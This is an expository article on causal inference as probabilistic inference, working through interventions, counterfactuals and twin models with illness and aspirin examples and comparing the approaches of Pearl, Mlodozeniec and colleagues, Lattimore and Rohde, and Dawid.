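# Interventions, counterfactuals and explanations as inference in probabilistic models

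## Probability models, causal models and three kinds of question

Causal inference studies the effects of actions and the causes of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the field's mathematical side to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Computer scientists, econometricians, epidemiologists and philosophers have added to it since.

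The field deals with three kinds of question. Interventional questions are about what would happen if an action were taken, for example how many patients would recover if all of them took a certain drug. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case, given what did happen, for example whether a patient who stayed ill without the drug would have recovered with it. Explanatory questions are about why something happened, for example why that patient stayed ill.

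Some researchers hold that a single probabilistic model can answer all of these questions by ordinary inference, which means calculating some probabilities from others. In *Position*, Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue this for interventions and counterfactuals, starting from a public disagreement about it between the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the statistician Andrew Gelman. Opponents reply that such questions need causal concepts that probability does not supply, or that explaining an outcome involves choices that can't be made by calculation. Both sides use much the same mathematics, most of which can be shown with three yes-or-no variables.

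### Joint distributions and conditioning

A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. For example, an imaginary illness can be described with three variables: severity Z (1 for severe, 0 for mild), treatment T (1 if the patient takes the drug, 0 if not) and recovery Y (1 if the patient recovers, 0 if not). Half of all cases are severe. Severely ill patients take the drug with probability 0.8, and mildly ill patients with probability 0.2. Mildly ill patients recover with probability 0.9 on the drug and 0.8 off it. For severely ill patients, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4.

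Multiplying these numbers out gives the observational distribution, which is the joint distribution of the variables when nobody interferes with the system. The combination "severe, treated, recovered", for instance, has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. Out of 100 typical patients:

| | Recovered | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 20 | 20 |
| Severe, untreated | 4 | 6 |
| Mild, treated | 9 | 1 |
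| Mild, untreated | 32 | 8 |

To condition on something is to keep only the cases in which it holds and to work out shares among those:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points for both the mildly ill and the severely ill, but it looks harmful when the two groups are combined. Of the 100 patients, 50 took the drug and 29 of them recovered, so P(Y = 1 | T = 1) = 0.58. Of the 50 who did not take it, 36 recovered, so P(Y = 1 | T = 0) = 0.72.

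Bayes' rule shows where the discrepancy comes from. It turns a conditional probability around:

P(B | A) = P(A | B) P(B) / P(A)

The probability of B given A is the earlier probability of B multiplied by how likely A is when B is true, divided by how likely A is overall. The posterior is the distribution over an unknown after conditioning on an observation. Here the probability that a treated patient is severely ill is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8, while for an untreated patient it is 0.2. The treated group does worse because most of its patients were severely ill before treatment.

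Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a version of it about headaches. In their model, people with worse headaches take more aspirin and also suffer for longer, so the expected length of a headache increases with the dose. This happens even in a variant of the model where aspirin has no effect.

### Bayesian networks

A table with one entry per combination soon becomes unmanageable, since n yes-or-no variables have 2ⁿ combinations. A Bayesian network cuts the table down. It is a directed graph without cycles, in which the arrows into a variable come from its "parents", and it factorises the joint distribution into one conditional distribution per variable:

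P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This means that once the values of a variable's parents are known, nothing else in the graph helps to predict it, except its own descendants. In their survey *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) borrow an example from Pearl in which the season affects both rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler, which together determine how slippery the pavement is. If each of the four variables had only two possible values, a full probability table would take 15 independent numbers, while the network would need nine.

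The network for the illness has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery and from treatment to recovery, so that

P(z, t, y) = P(z) P(t | z) P(y | t, z)

This graph connects every pair of variables, so it assumes no independence. By the product rule of probability, any distribution over three variables can be written in this form. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that we can also reverse some of the arrows and still represent the same distribution, provided no cycle appears. The direction of an arrow therefore need not mean anything causal when a Bayesian network only describes the observational distribution.

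### Interventions

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with the lights in a house. Someone who sees the lights on infers that somebody is home, but someone who switches them on does not infer that anybody else is there.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the mechanism that sets X so that X takes the value x, and leaves the other mechanisms as they were. The assumption behind the definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, is that mechanisms are autonomous: it is possible to disrupt one and leave the rest running. In a Bayesian network whose arrows represent mechanisms, the effect on the formula is simple. The factor for the variable being set drops out and all the others stay. For the illness that leaves

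P(z, y | do(T = t)) = P(z) P(y | t, z)

and adding up over severity gives

P(y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z)

If everyone takes the drug, the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If nobody does, it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. So the drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points, even though the rate was fourteen points lower among treated patients than among untreated ones.

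It helps to put the conditional probability in the same form:

P(y | T = t) = Σ_z P(y | t, z) P(z | t)

The two expressions differ only in the weights. Conditioning weights the severe cases by their share among the treated (0.8), and intervening weights them by their share in the population (0.5). Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the effect of T on Y as confounded whenever P(y | t) and P(y | do(T = t)) differ. A randomised trial removes this difference by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug. Severity is then the same on average in both groups, so P(z | t) equals P(z), and plain conditioning on the trial's data gives 0.70 and 0.60.

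The direction of the arrows now matters. If the arrow runs from treatment to severity, as it might if doctors recorded severity only after the drug had begun to act, the intervention leaves the factor P(z | t) unchanged, and the recovery rate under do(T = 1) is 0.58. If severity still influences both other variables but the arrow between treatment and recovery runs from recovery to treatment, setting the treatment does not affect recovery, and the answer is the overall rate of 0.65. All of these graphs reproduce the table of 100 patients exactly, and no amount of further data of the same kind would favour one over another. We prefer the original graph because of knowledge from outside the table, chiefly that severity came before treatment and treatment before recovery.

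### Structural causal models and the three-step recipe

Conditional probabilities describe groups. A question about one patient calls for something finer, and the usual tool is a structural causal model, in which each variable is a deterministic function of its direct causes and a noise term:

X = f(parents of X, N)

The noise term N stands for everything else that affects X. Together, the values of all the noise terms determine every variable in the model. Pearl named his theory of counterfactuals "structural" after the equation models that econometricians developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Definitions vary slightly. Mlodozeniec and colleagues require the noise terms to be independent of one another, whereas Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, allow any distribution over them, so an unrecorded factor can influence two variables at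 once.

In one such model of recovery, each patient has a number N, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and recovers if N is below the recovery probability for the patient's severity and treatment. With suitable functions for severity and treatment, the model reproduces the table.

Take a severely ill patient who went without the drug and did not recover. To find out whether the drug would have helped, one follows three steps, which Kaddour and colleagues give under the names that Pearl's followers use:

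1. Abduction: infer the noise from what happened. An untreated severe case recovers if N is below 0.4. This patient did not, so N lies between 0.4 and 1.
2. Action: change the mechanism. Replace the function that sets treatment with T = 1.
3. Prediction: work out the outcome in the changed model, using the noise inferred in step 1. A treated severe case recovers if N is below 0.5. The stretch from 0.4 to 0.5 is one sixth of the stretch from 0.4 to 1, so the answer is about 0.17.

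For severely ill patients in general, the answer to the interventional question is 0.5. The counterfactual answer is lower because this patient has already turned out to be a hard case, and the recipe carries that information into the hypothetical setting. The counterfactual calculation uses the posterior distribution of the noise instead of the prior used in the interventional calculation.

However, the figure of 0.17 depends on a modelling choice. Suppose instead that each patient has two independent noise numbers, one governing recovery with the drug and the other governing recovery without it. This model also reproduces the table and gives the same values of 0.70 for universal treatment and 0.60 for no treatment. But now a patient's failure to recover without the drug carries no information about whether they would have recovered with it, and the counterfactual answer is 0.5. Even a perfect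 randomised trial could not distinguish between 0.17 and 0.5, because no patient goes through the same illness both with and without the drug. Mossé and colleagues cite a general theorem by Bareinboim and others that, outside special cases, observational data do not settle interventional questions and experimental data do not settle counterfactual ones.

### What an explanatory question asks for

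The questions above specify a change, and the answer is a probability. In an explanatory question, such as "Why did this patient not recover?", the outcome of a single case is already known, and the answer is the event, or the few events, that brought it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* distinguishes claims about single events, such as "event c caused event e", from general claims, such as "smoking causes cancer". Explanations of outcomes mostly need claims about single events.

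The example has several candidates: the severity of the illness, the missing drug, and whatever made N as high as it was. The probability of 0.17 is relevant to the second, but somebody still has to decide how large such a probability must be before the missing drug counts as a cause, and whether to mention it ahead of the severity.

Pearl's "ladder of causation", which Kaddour and colleagues reproduce, has rungs for seeing, doing and imagining, but no separate rung for explaining. The question "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is on the imagining rung, alongside ordinary counterfactuals. This suggests that explanation is a use of counterfactuals, which is disputed. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes Halpern and Pearl's test for actual causes as the most prominent.

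### Three meanings of "just inference"

People who say that answering a causal question is "just inference" can mean at least three things, and disputes over the claim depend largely on which one they mean.

The claim may mean that the query can be written as a probability in some model. In the treatment example, we can add a second set of variables Z\*, T\*, Y\* for a hypothetical setting in which everyone takes the drug. If we assume that severity has the same distribution there and that recovery depends on severity and treatment in the same way, the recovery rate under the intervention is P(Y\* = 1). Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this meaning when they call probabilistic modelling sufficient for causal inference, and they insist that the modeller must supply the assumptions that link the two settings. In this sense the claim is hard to deny but fairly weak, since 0.17 and 0.5 are both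 probabilities in some model of the same patient.

A stronger meaning is that the query is identifiable, meaning that the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the available kind fix its value uniquely. The 0.70 is identifiable from records of severity, treatment and recovery together with the original graph. Without the graph it is not identifiable, as the rival answers of 0.65 and 0.58 show. The counterfactual probability for the single patient is not identifiable even with the graph and a trial, unless someone also specifies how the noise enters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues quote Pearl's remark that "there is no way to answer causal questions without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". The remark is easiest to defend as a point about identifiability from the observational distribution, and on that reading it is compatible with their own position.

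Sometimes the right assumptions identify an effect even though nobody has recorded the confounder. Mossé and colleagues give the standard case. Suppose that smoking (X) affects cancer (Y) only through tar in the lungs (Z), and that an unmeasured factor such as genotype may influence both smoking and cancer but does not act directly on tar. Then

P(y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

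Every term on the right-hand side comes from the observational distribution of the three recorded variables, so the causal content is all in the assumptions that justify the equation. Mossé and colleagues similarly describe much of statistics as an attempt to turn an inductive problem into a deductive one, in which assumptions and data together entail a conclusion. A standard Bayesian analysis also fits this description, with a prior among its assumptions. It returns a posterior for a causal effect whether or not the effect is identifiable, so obtaining a posterior does not show that the data determined the effect.

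Finally, the remark may mean that standard algorithms can compute the query. The main result of Mossé and colleagues supports the unified view on this point. They show how to translate problems of causal reasoning systematically into problems of purely probabilistic reasoning, with no jump in computational complexity. Their result concerns the computation needed to get from assumptions and data to a conclusion, and it does not remove the need for causal assumptions.

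Both tasks are equally hard, and neither is easy in general. Eiter and Lukasiewicz, cited by Mossé and colleagues, showed that finding the probability of a specific causal query in a given model is complete for #P, a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. In *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality*, van der Zander, Bläser and Liśkiewicz (2023) studied languages that can express probabilistic and causal reasoning in full. They proved that deciding whether any model satisfies a given set of statements in such a language is complete for a new complexity class, roughly that of deciding whether an enormous system of polynomial equations and inequalities, written in compressed form, has a solution in real numbers. With three yes-or-no variables, the sums can be done by hand. For large models without a convenient structure, a query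 may be expressible and identifiable but still too hard to compute exactly in practice, so people have to settle for approximations.

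## The case that one joint model answers questions about interventions

Mlodozeniec and colleagues start from a rule that David MacKay quotes in his 2003 textbook: always write down the probability of everything. For a question about an intervention, "everything" includes the situation after the intervention. They therefore write one joint distribution, which they call a twin model, over both the setting that produced the data and a hypothetical setting in which somebody has intervened. Then they condition on the data. They regard do-notation and related tools as useful but not necessary, because the joint distribution can itself include the assumptions about what an intervention changes.

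### The aspirin model

Their main example is a survey of people who choose their own dose of aspirin. Each person has a headache of initial severity Z, takes a dose T, and waits a time Y for the headache to end. The model is

T = Zᵃ ε_T

Y = Zᵇ ε_Y / Tᶜ

where ε_T and ε_Y are noise terms. Severity and both noise terms have log-normal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow a normal bell curve. Taking logarithms turns the model into two straight-line equations:

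log T = a log Z + log ε_T

log Y = b log Z − c log T + log ε_Y

The number a measures how much more aspirin people take for a worse headache, b measures how much longer a worse headache lasts, and c measures how well aspirin works. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use a = 1.5, b = 2.68 and c = 1 in their simulation. With c = 1, doubling the dose halves the headache's duration, other things being equal. Log Z has mean μ_Z = 3.95, and the standard deviations of log Z, log ε_T and log ε_Y are σ_Z = 0.15, σ_T = 0.07 and σ_Y = 0.05.

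Now suppose that an analyst ignores severity and fits a straight line to log duration against log dose. The slope of that line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of log dose. From the equations above,

var(log T) = a²σ_Z² + σ_T² = 0.0506 + 0.0049 = 0.0555

cov(log T, log Y) = abσ_Z² − c var(log T)

slope = abσ_Z² / (a²σ_Z² + σ_T²) − c = 0.0905 / 0.0555 − 1 ≈ +0.63

So people who take twice the dose have headaches that last about 55 per cent longer, since 2 to the power 0.63 is about 1.55. The −c in the formula is the real effect of aspirin. The other term, 1.63, comes from confounding by severity and would be the whole slope if aspirin did nothing.

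Mlodozeniec and colleagues' printed formula for the average duration at a given dose mistakenly uses the dose instead of its logarithm, and its denominator is not the variance of log dose, as it should be. The covariance matrix in their appendix is correct and gives the same slope of 0.63.

### Adding the intervened setting

The question is how long headaches would last on average if we assigned people a dose d, however bad their headaches were. The twin model has three more variables, Z\*, T\* and Y\*, for severity, dose and duration in that hypothetical setting. Writing p for distributions in the observed setting and q for distributions in the hypothetical one, Mlodozeniec and colleagues assume the following:

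- q(z) = p(z). People's headaches are as severe as before.
- q(y | t, z) = p(y | t, z). Aspirin acts on the body as before.
- q(t) puts all its probability on d, whatever the severity. This replaces p(t | z), the rule by which people chose their own doses.

Nobody knows the values of a, b, c and the other parameters in advance, so the model also includes a prior distribution over them. If θ stands for all the parameters together and i runs over the people in the survey, the full joint distribution is

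p(z\*, t\*, y\*, θ, data) = p(θ) × ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ | θ) p(tᵢ | zᵢ, θ) p(yᵢ | tᵢ, zᵢ, θ) × p(z\* | θ) q(t\*) p(y\* | t\*, z\*, θ)

The product over i describes the survey, and the last three factors describe the hypothetical setting. The two settings share only the parameters θ, so we can learn about Y\* from the survey only by learning about θ. The formula also assumes that different people's headaches are independent given θ.

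What remains is calculation. Bayes' rule gives the posterior p(θ | data), and the answer is an average over it:

E[Y\* | data] = ∫ E[Y\* | θ] p(θ | data) dθ

In the aspirin model the inner expectation has an exact form. With the dose fixed at d, log Y\* is normal with mean bμ_Z − c log d and variance b²σ_Z² + σ_Y². The mean of a log-normal variable is the exponential of the mean of its logarithm plus half the variance, so

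E[Y\* | θ] = d⁻ᶜ exp(bμ_Z + (b²σ_Z² + σ_Y²) / 2)

On a log scale the slope is now −c, or −1 with the parameters above. Neither a nor σ_T appears in the formula, because they only describe how people choose their doses. If we read doses as milligrams and durations as minutes, the parameters give these averages:

| Dose | Average headache among people who chose this dose | Average headache if we assign everyone this dose |
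|---|---|---|
| 250 mg | 83 minutes | 172 minutes |
| 500 mg | 128 minutes | 86 minutes |

These figures depend heavily on the shape of the equations. In this model a person with a headache of median severity takes about 374 mg, and doses vary so little at a given severity that fewer than one such person in 50,000 would choose 500 mg or more. The survey therefore contains almost nobody who had a headache of median severity and took 500 mg. The answer of 86 minutes relies on the equation for Y still holding where there are hardly any data. Another equation could fit the survey equally well and give a different answer.

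### Choosing what carries over

An intervention can change doses without setting them all to one value. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider a health department that recommends more aspirin. People would still take more for a worse headache, so the modeller replaces p(t | z) with another distribution that still depends on z. For instance, if everyone took twice their present dose, the average headache in the model would fall from about 108 minutes to 54.

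The hard part is deciding which parts of the observed setting to keep. Suppose the survey also recorded, some time after the dose, each person's level of prostaglandins, the compounds through which aspirin relieves pain. A modeller who treated this variable like severity, keeping its overall distribution the same whatever the dose, would leave out the main route by which aspirin works, and the model would understate the drug's effect.

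A missing variable causes a different problem. People may choose their dose partly according to whether they have a fever, and a fever may indicate a type of headache on which aspirin works differently. If nobody recorded fever, the twin model still gives an answer, but not a prediction of what would happen if we assigned the dose regardless of fever. As a first check, Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest looking at when each measurement was made. One from before the treatment decision may be a confounder, whereas one from after it can't have influenced the decision. They add that unrecorded factors can still link a later measurement to the decision.

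The twin model has a practical advantage when some of the data come from an experiment. If there is a trial of aspirin as well as the survey, the modeller adds the trial's results as another group of factors with the same θ and conditions on all the data at once. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs can handle this case too, but they find the joint model more natural.

### Lattimore and Rohde's construction

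In the aspirin example the modeller decides by hand what the two settings share. Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, had already turned this into a procedure. It starts from a causal graph and an intervention do(T = t), and it has four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph for the observed setting, repeated once for each recorded case.
2. Give each variable V a parameter θ_V, which governs the distribution of V given its parents.
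3. Draw the graph again for the intervened setting, with new names for the variables, with T fixed at t and with no arrows into T.
4. Connect each θ_V to the new copy of V as well, for every variable except T.

The result is an ordinary Bayesian network, to which standard Bayesian inference applies. Lattimore and Rohde test it on a case of Simpson's paradox with 850 patients, two treatments and a third variable Z. The table gives the number of patients with a good outcome:

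| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| Z = 1 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| All patients | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

Suppose first that Z influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, as severity did in the illness example. Lattimore and Rohde first solve the problem with the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for removing a "do" from an expression when the graph permits. The probability of a good outcome is 0.438 if everyone receives treatment 0 and 0.636 if everyone receives treatment 1. They then solve it with their construction, giving every unknown probability a uniform prior. For these data, that amounts to adding one imaginary good case and one imaginary bad case to each group, so 36 of 40 becomes 37 of 42. The answers are 0.439 and 0.630. The difference comes from the prior and shrinks as the data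 grow, as long as every combination of treatment and Z can occur.

If treatment influences Z instead, the new copy of Z keeps its dependence on treatment, and the do-calculus gives the plain conditional probabilities of 0.556 and 0.54. Treatment 0 is now the better choice, although the data are the same. Lattimore and Rohde's construction again gives nearly the same figures because it takes the same graph as input. It translates the causal assumptions into a probability model but does not replace them, and Lattimore and Rohde say it is critical to model assumptions about the intervention explicitly.

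*Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), a shorter companion paper, describes the advantage of a single model as mostly conceptual, since it lets Bayesian statisticians work in a framework they already know. The single model is also more cumbersome and takes more computation. The paper also applies the method to problems with hidden confounders, where the prior can matter however much data there is.

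### Dawid's regime indicators

The statistician Philip Dawid connects the settings in a third way, based on decision theory. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) imagines having a headache and deciding whether to take two aspirins. He needs only two probability distributions for how long the headache will last, one for each choice, and then picks the choice with the smaller expected loss. Records of other people's headaches matter only insofar as they help him work out those distributions. He later suggested "assisted decision making" as a better name for most of what people call causal inference.

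Such records usually come from people who chose for themselves. To connect their situation with his own, Dawid adds a regime indicator, F_T, which is 1 when somebody imposes the treatment, 0 when somebody imposes the control, and "idle" when nobody interferes. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2020) credits Pearl with pioneering such variables in 1993 and remarks that Pearl soon largely abandoned them, for reasons Dawid finds obscure.

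The simplest causal assumption is then a statement of conditional independence:

Y is independent of F_T, given T

In other words, once we know whether a person took aspirin, it makes no difference to our prediction whether they chose to or somebody made them. This is false in the aspirin survey, because people who choose aspirin tend to have worse headaches. It becomes more plausible once severity is in the model, where two statements do the work:

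Z is independent of F_T

Y is independent of F_T, given T and Z

The adjustment formula for the illness example follows from them in one line:

P(y | F_T = t) = Σ_z P(y | t, z, F_T = t) P(z | F_T = t) = Σ_z P(y | t, z, F_T = idle) P(z | F_T = idle)

The first step follows from the ordinary rules of probability and the fact that T = t whenever F_T = t. The second step uses the two independence statements to replace each interventional term with one we can estimate from records. In Dawid's notation, P(y | do(T = t)) is the conditional probability P(y | F_T = t).

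On a graph, F_T has an arrow into T but none into Z or Y, and the missing arrows express the assumptions. Dawid gives the arrows no other causal meaning. An arrow from one recorded variable to another need not represent an effect, because it only helps define which independence statements hold.

The indicator F_T has no probability distribution. It labels which distribution applies, and nobody needs to say how likely an intervention is. The standard theory of conditional independence deals with random variables, so Constantinou and Dawid extended it in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015). In the extended theory, a variable without a distribution may appear only as a conditioning variable, at least in the premises and conclusions of an argument.

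Richardson and Robins object in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) that some of Dawid's proofs depart from this framework. With several treatments there are several indicators, which the proofs treat as independent. Dawid calls this assumption "fictitious" but defends it as a harmless trick that plays no part in the premises or conclusions. Richardson and Robins show that his conclusions are still correct because of the special structure of the states that the indicators can take, so the dispute affects the rigour of the proofs but not the use of the method.

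### Where the assumption of unchanged mechanisms enters

All three approaches lead to the same adjustment formula and assume that every mechanism except the one for T stays the same. They differ in where they make that assumption.

| | Form of the model | Unchanged mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | One distribution over both settings | The modeller sets q equal to p for chosen conditional distributions |
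| Lattimore and Rohde | One distribution over both settings, built from a causal graph | Both copies of each variable except T have the same parameter |
| Dawid | One distribution for each value of F_T | Z is independent of F_T, and so is Y given T and Z |

The difference is clearest when the assumption fails. Suppose that people who choose their own dose take it as soon as the pain starts, while people who are assigned a dose have to wait an hour for it. Headaches then last longer in the intervened setting, even for the same severity and dose. In the aspirin model, q(y | t, z) would need its own formula. In Lattimore and Rohde's construction, Y\* would need its own parameter, and Dawid would draw an arrow from F_T to Y. Whichever notation we use, we can't learn the effect of assigning a dose from the survey until we specify how the two settings differ.

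Dawid's version fits the phrase "one joint model" least well, since it is a family of distributions indexed by regime. We could turn it into a single distribution by choosing the regime at random, but every result is conditional on F_T, so the probabilities of the regimes would make no difference. His version also separates the causal assumption from estimation. The equalities between regimes are about the distributions themselves and would matter even if we knew the observational distribution exactly. In the other two approaches, the same equalities are expressed as shared parameters, which also determine how a finite set of records affects the answer.

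### The do-notation as shorthand

The unified view treats "do" as an operation that takes one model and returns another. Let M be a Bayesian network for the illness example, with its graph and conditional distributions. Applying do(T = 1) to M gives a new network M′, in which T has no parents and always equals 1. P(y | do(T = 1)) means the probability of y in M′. Despite the similar notation, conditioning on T = 1 selects cases within M, whereas do(T = 1) changes the model before any cases are selected.

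The order of intervening and conditioning matters when an expression contains both. P(Z = 1 | Y = 1, do(T = 1)) is the share of severe cases among the patients who recover when everyone takes the drug. In the illness example this is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 36 per cent. Without the "do", P(Z = 1 | Y = 1, T = 1) is the share of severe cases among patients who chose to take the drug and then recovered, which is 20 out of 29, or about 69 per cent.

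Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the operation for any Bayesian network and any variable, and they allow the new version of the variable to have new parents and a new distribution. The full twin model adds parameters that both networks share and assumes that the two settings are independent given those parameters. The graph of the observed setting and the rule for changing it then specify everything that the aspirin example spelled out by hand. The rules of the do-calculus follow from this definition and the laws of probability, so anyone who can derive a result with the do-calculus could also derive it without the do-calculus, though perhaps with more work.

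Ordinary conditioning on a randomised trial's data gives the same answers as "do", whatever share of patients the trial assigns to each treatment. Proponents of using one joint model therefore also read P(y | do(T = t)) as ordinary conditioning in an imaginary randomised trial.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues illustrate the limits of this shorthand with a casino game in which a player throws a die and draws that many cards. With a six-sided die, a graph can have six nodes for the cards, some of which may stay empty. If the die could show any whole number, the graph would need infinitely many nodes, although the rules would still fit into a short program. A modeller can write down the game as played and the game with the die fixed at a chosen number, and compare them, without drawing a graph.

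With the shorthand, the result also depends on which of several equally well-fitting graphs the modeller draws, as in the illness example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this a "complete non-issue" for a twin model, where the modeller has to state how the settings are related. That is true of the notation, but the modeller still faces the same choice when deciding which distribution to carry over between settings. Carrying over p(z) gives the earlier recovery rate of 0.70, and carrying over p(z | t) gives 0.58.

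Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the word "causal" in "causal Bayesian network" to mean that the modeller intends to apply the intervention rule to the graph and expects the results to match what would happen under real interventions. In their view, the word adds nothing mathematical. They consider Pearl's definition close to this. He calls a network causal relative to a given collection of interventional distributions if the rule reproduces them. Under either definition, a causal network's predictions can be wrong, and a randomised trial is the most direct way to check them.

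## The case that counterfactuals are conditional probabilities across two worlds

A twin model for an intervention links the observed setting to the hypothetical one only through parameters, which describe people in general. A counterfactual query is about one case, so the two settings, often called worlds, must also share something about that case, such as how bad one person's headache was. The answer to the query is then the conditional probability of a hypothetical outcome given what actually happened.

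The idea came from the structural side of the debate, where Balke and Pearl published it in 1994 as the "twin network". Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe their own twin model as closely related, but they disagree with the standard structural account about how much the two worlds have to share.

### The twin network

Take again the severely ill patient who went without the drug and did not recover. One copy of the model can't hold both the facts and the hypothesis. If we replace the treatment mechanism with T = 1 and then condition on the fact that T was 0, we are conditioning on an event with probability zero. Balke and Pearl therefore use two copies. Kiesel, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2023), in *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, give the construction, which comes to four steps:

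1. Add a hypothetical counterpart X\* for every variable X.
2. Give X\* the same function and the same noise term as X, but let it depend on the counterparts of X's parents.
3. Carry out the intervention among the counterparts only.
4. Condition the original variables on what happened, and read off the distribution of the counterparts.

In the first recovery model, a severely ill patient recovers if the noise number N is below 0.4 without the drug, or below 0.5 with it. In the twin network the same N determines both Y and Y\*, so the joint distribution for severely ill patients is:

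| | Would recover with the drug | Would not recover with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers without the drug | 0.4 | 0 |
| Does not recover without the drug | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Our patient is in the second row, so the answer is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17, which matches the result of the three-step recipe. A trial would give us only the row and column totals.

The match is general. Write e for everything we observed and n for a full set of noise values. Then

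P(y\* | e) = Σₙ P(y\* | n) P(n | e)

Once we know the noise, the equations of the hypothetical copy determine y\*, so e gives no further information about it. Abduction produces P(n | e). The action is replacing the mechanism in the hypothetical copy, and the prediction is averaging P(y\* | n) over the noise.

The recipe is the less convenient of the two methods because it requires us to store the joint posterior of all the noise terms, and terms that were independent beforehand usually become dependent. If a road is wet and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it, evidence against rain is evidence for the sprinkler. Kiesel and colleagues explain that Balke and Pearl devised the twin network to avoid storing this posterior. Continuous variables make the recipe harder still, because exact measurements can confine the noise values to a curve, where they have no ordinary probability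 density. Mlodozeniec and colleagues need measure theory to apply the recipe to their aspirin model, but not to apply the twin model.

### The friend's headache

In their example, a friend had a headache before an exam. She remembers how much aspirin she took and how long the headache lasted, but not how bad it was at the start. The question is whether a larger dose would have ended the headache before the exam.

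In the twin model for this question, both worlds contain the same severity Z:

p(z, t, y, t\*, y\* | θ) = p(z | θ) × p(t | z, θ) p(y | t, z, θ) × q(t\*) p(y\* | t\*, z, θ)

After the shared severity come two factors for what happened and two for the hypothetical world. The survey of other people's headaches contributes through the parameters θ, as before. For known parameters, the answer is

p(y\* | t, y, θ) = ∫ p(y\* | t\*, z, θ) p(z | t, y, θ) dz

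and for unknown parameters we average this over the posterior of θ.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues leave the friend's dose and duration as symbols. Suppose that she took 250 mg, that her headache lasted 100 minutes, and that the survey was large enough to fix the parameters at the values given earlier. Three pieces of information then bear on the logarithm of her severity:

- In the population, it has mean 3.95 and standard deviation 0.15.
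- Her choice of dose suggests log 250 / 1.5 = 3.68, with a standard error of 0.07 / 1.5 = 0.047.
- The duration, after allowing for the dose, suggests (log 100 + log 250) / 2.68 = 3.78, with a standard error of 0.05 / 2.68 = 0.019.

Everything here is normal on the log scale, so the posterior mean is an average of these three figures, each weighted by one over its squared error. The posterior mean is 3.77, with a standard deviation of 0.017, and the duration has about 85 per cent of the weight. With 500 mg, the logarithm of her headache's duration would have had mean 2.68 × 3.768 − log 500 = 3.88 and standard deviation 0.068, so the headache would have lasted about 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent range from 42 to 55.

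The average for everyone assigned 500 mg was 86 minutes. The friend's figure is much lower because her headache was milder than most. Both figures depend on the equation for Y holding where the survey has hardly any data.

The two worlds share the headache's severity but not the dose, and no arrow runs from severity to T\*, because somebody else has set the dose in the hypothetical world. If we kept that arrow and conditioned on T\* = 500 mg, the hypothetical dose would count as evidence about the real headache. That would raise our estimate of its severity, and the predicted duration would be 55 minutes instead of 49. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this "somewhat paradoxical".

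### Which noise to share

The figure of 49 minutes assumes that the noise term ε_Y, which covers every influence on duration apart from severity and dose, takes a fresh value in the hypothetical world. If the two worlds share ε_Y as well, severity cancels out:

Y\* = Zᵇ ε_Y / T\*ᶜ = Y (T / T\*)ᶜ

When the two worlds share the same noise, doubling the dose halves the friend's headache to exactly 50 minutes. Drawing fresh noise instead gives a distribution with an average of 49 minutes. If the exam began 48 minutes after she took the aspirin, the larger dose would certainly not have helped in time under shared noise, but would have helped with probability 0.43 under fresh noise. For the severely ill patient, even the averages differ widely. Sharing N gives 0.17, while drawing it afresh gives 0.5, the same answer as when each patient had two independent noise numbers.

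The standard definition of a counterfactual in a structural causal model shares all of the noise between the two worlds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think that whether to share noise should depend on what it represents. If ε_Y reflects the friend's weight or age, it should stay the same, since the question is about the same person. But it might reflect small differences in the amount of active substance between tablets, and there is little reason to expect a 500 mg tablet to deviate from its label in the same way as the 250 mg tablet she took. In machine learning, people also add noise to absorb a model's errors or make it easier to train. This noise corresponds to nothing in the world, so it is hard to say what sharing it would mean. They conclude that always sharing all of the noise requires stronger assumptions than many questions need.

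A structural modeller can reply that the rule is less strict than it sounds, because the modeller chooses the noise terms. If tablets vary, the model can have one noise term for the 250 mg tablet and another for the 500 mg tablet. Both terms keep their values across the two worlds, and the equation for duration uses the term for the tablet taken. If all of ε_Y is variation between tablets, this model gives the same range as fresh noise, 42 to 55 minutes.

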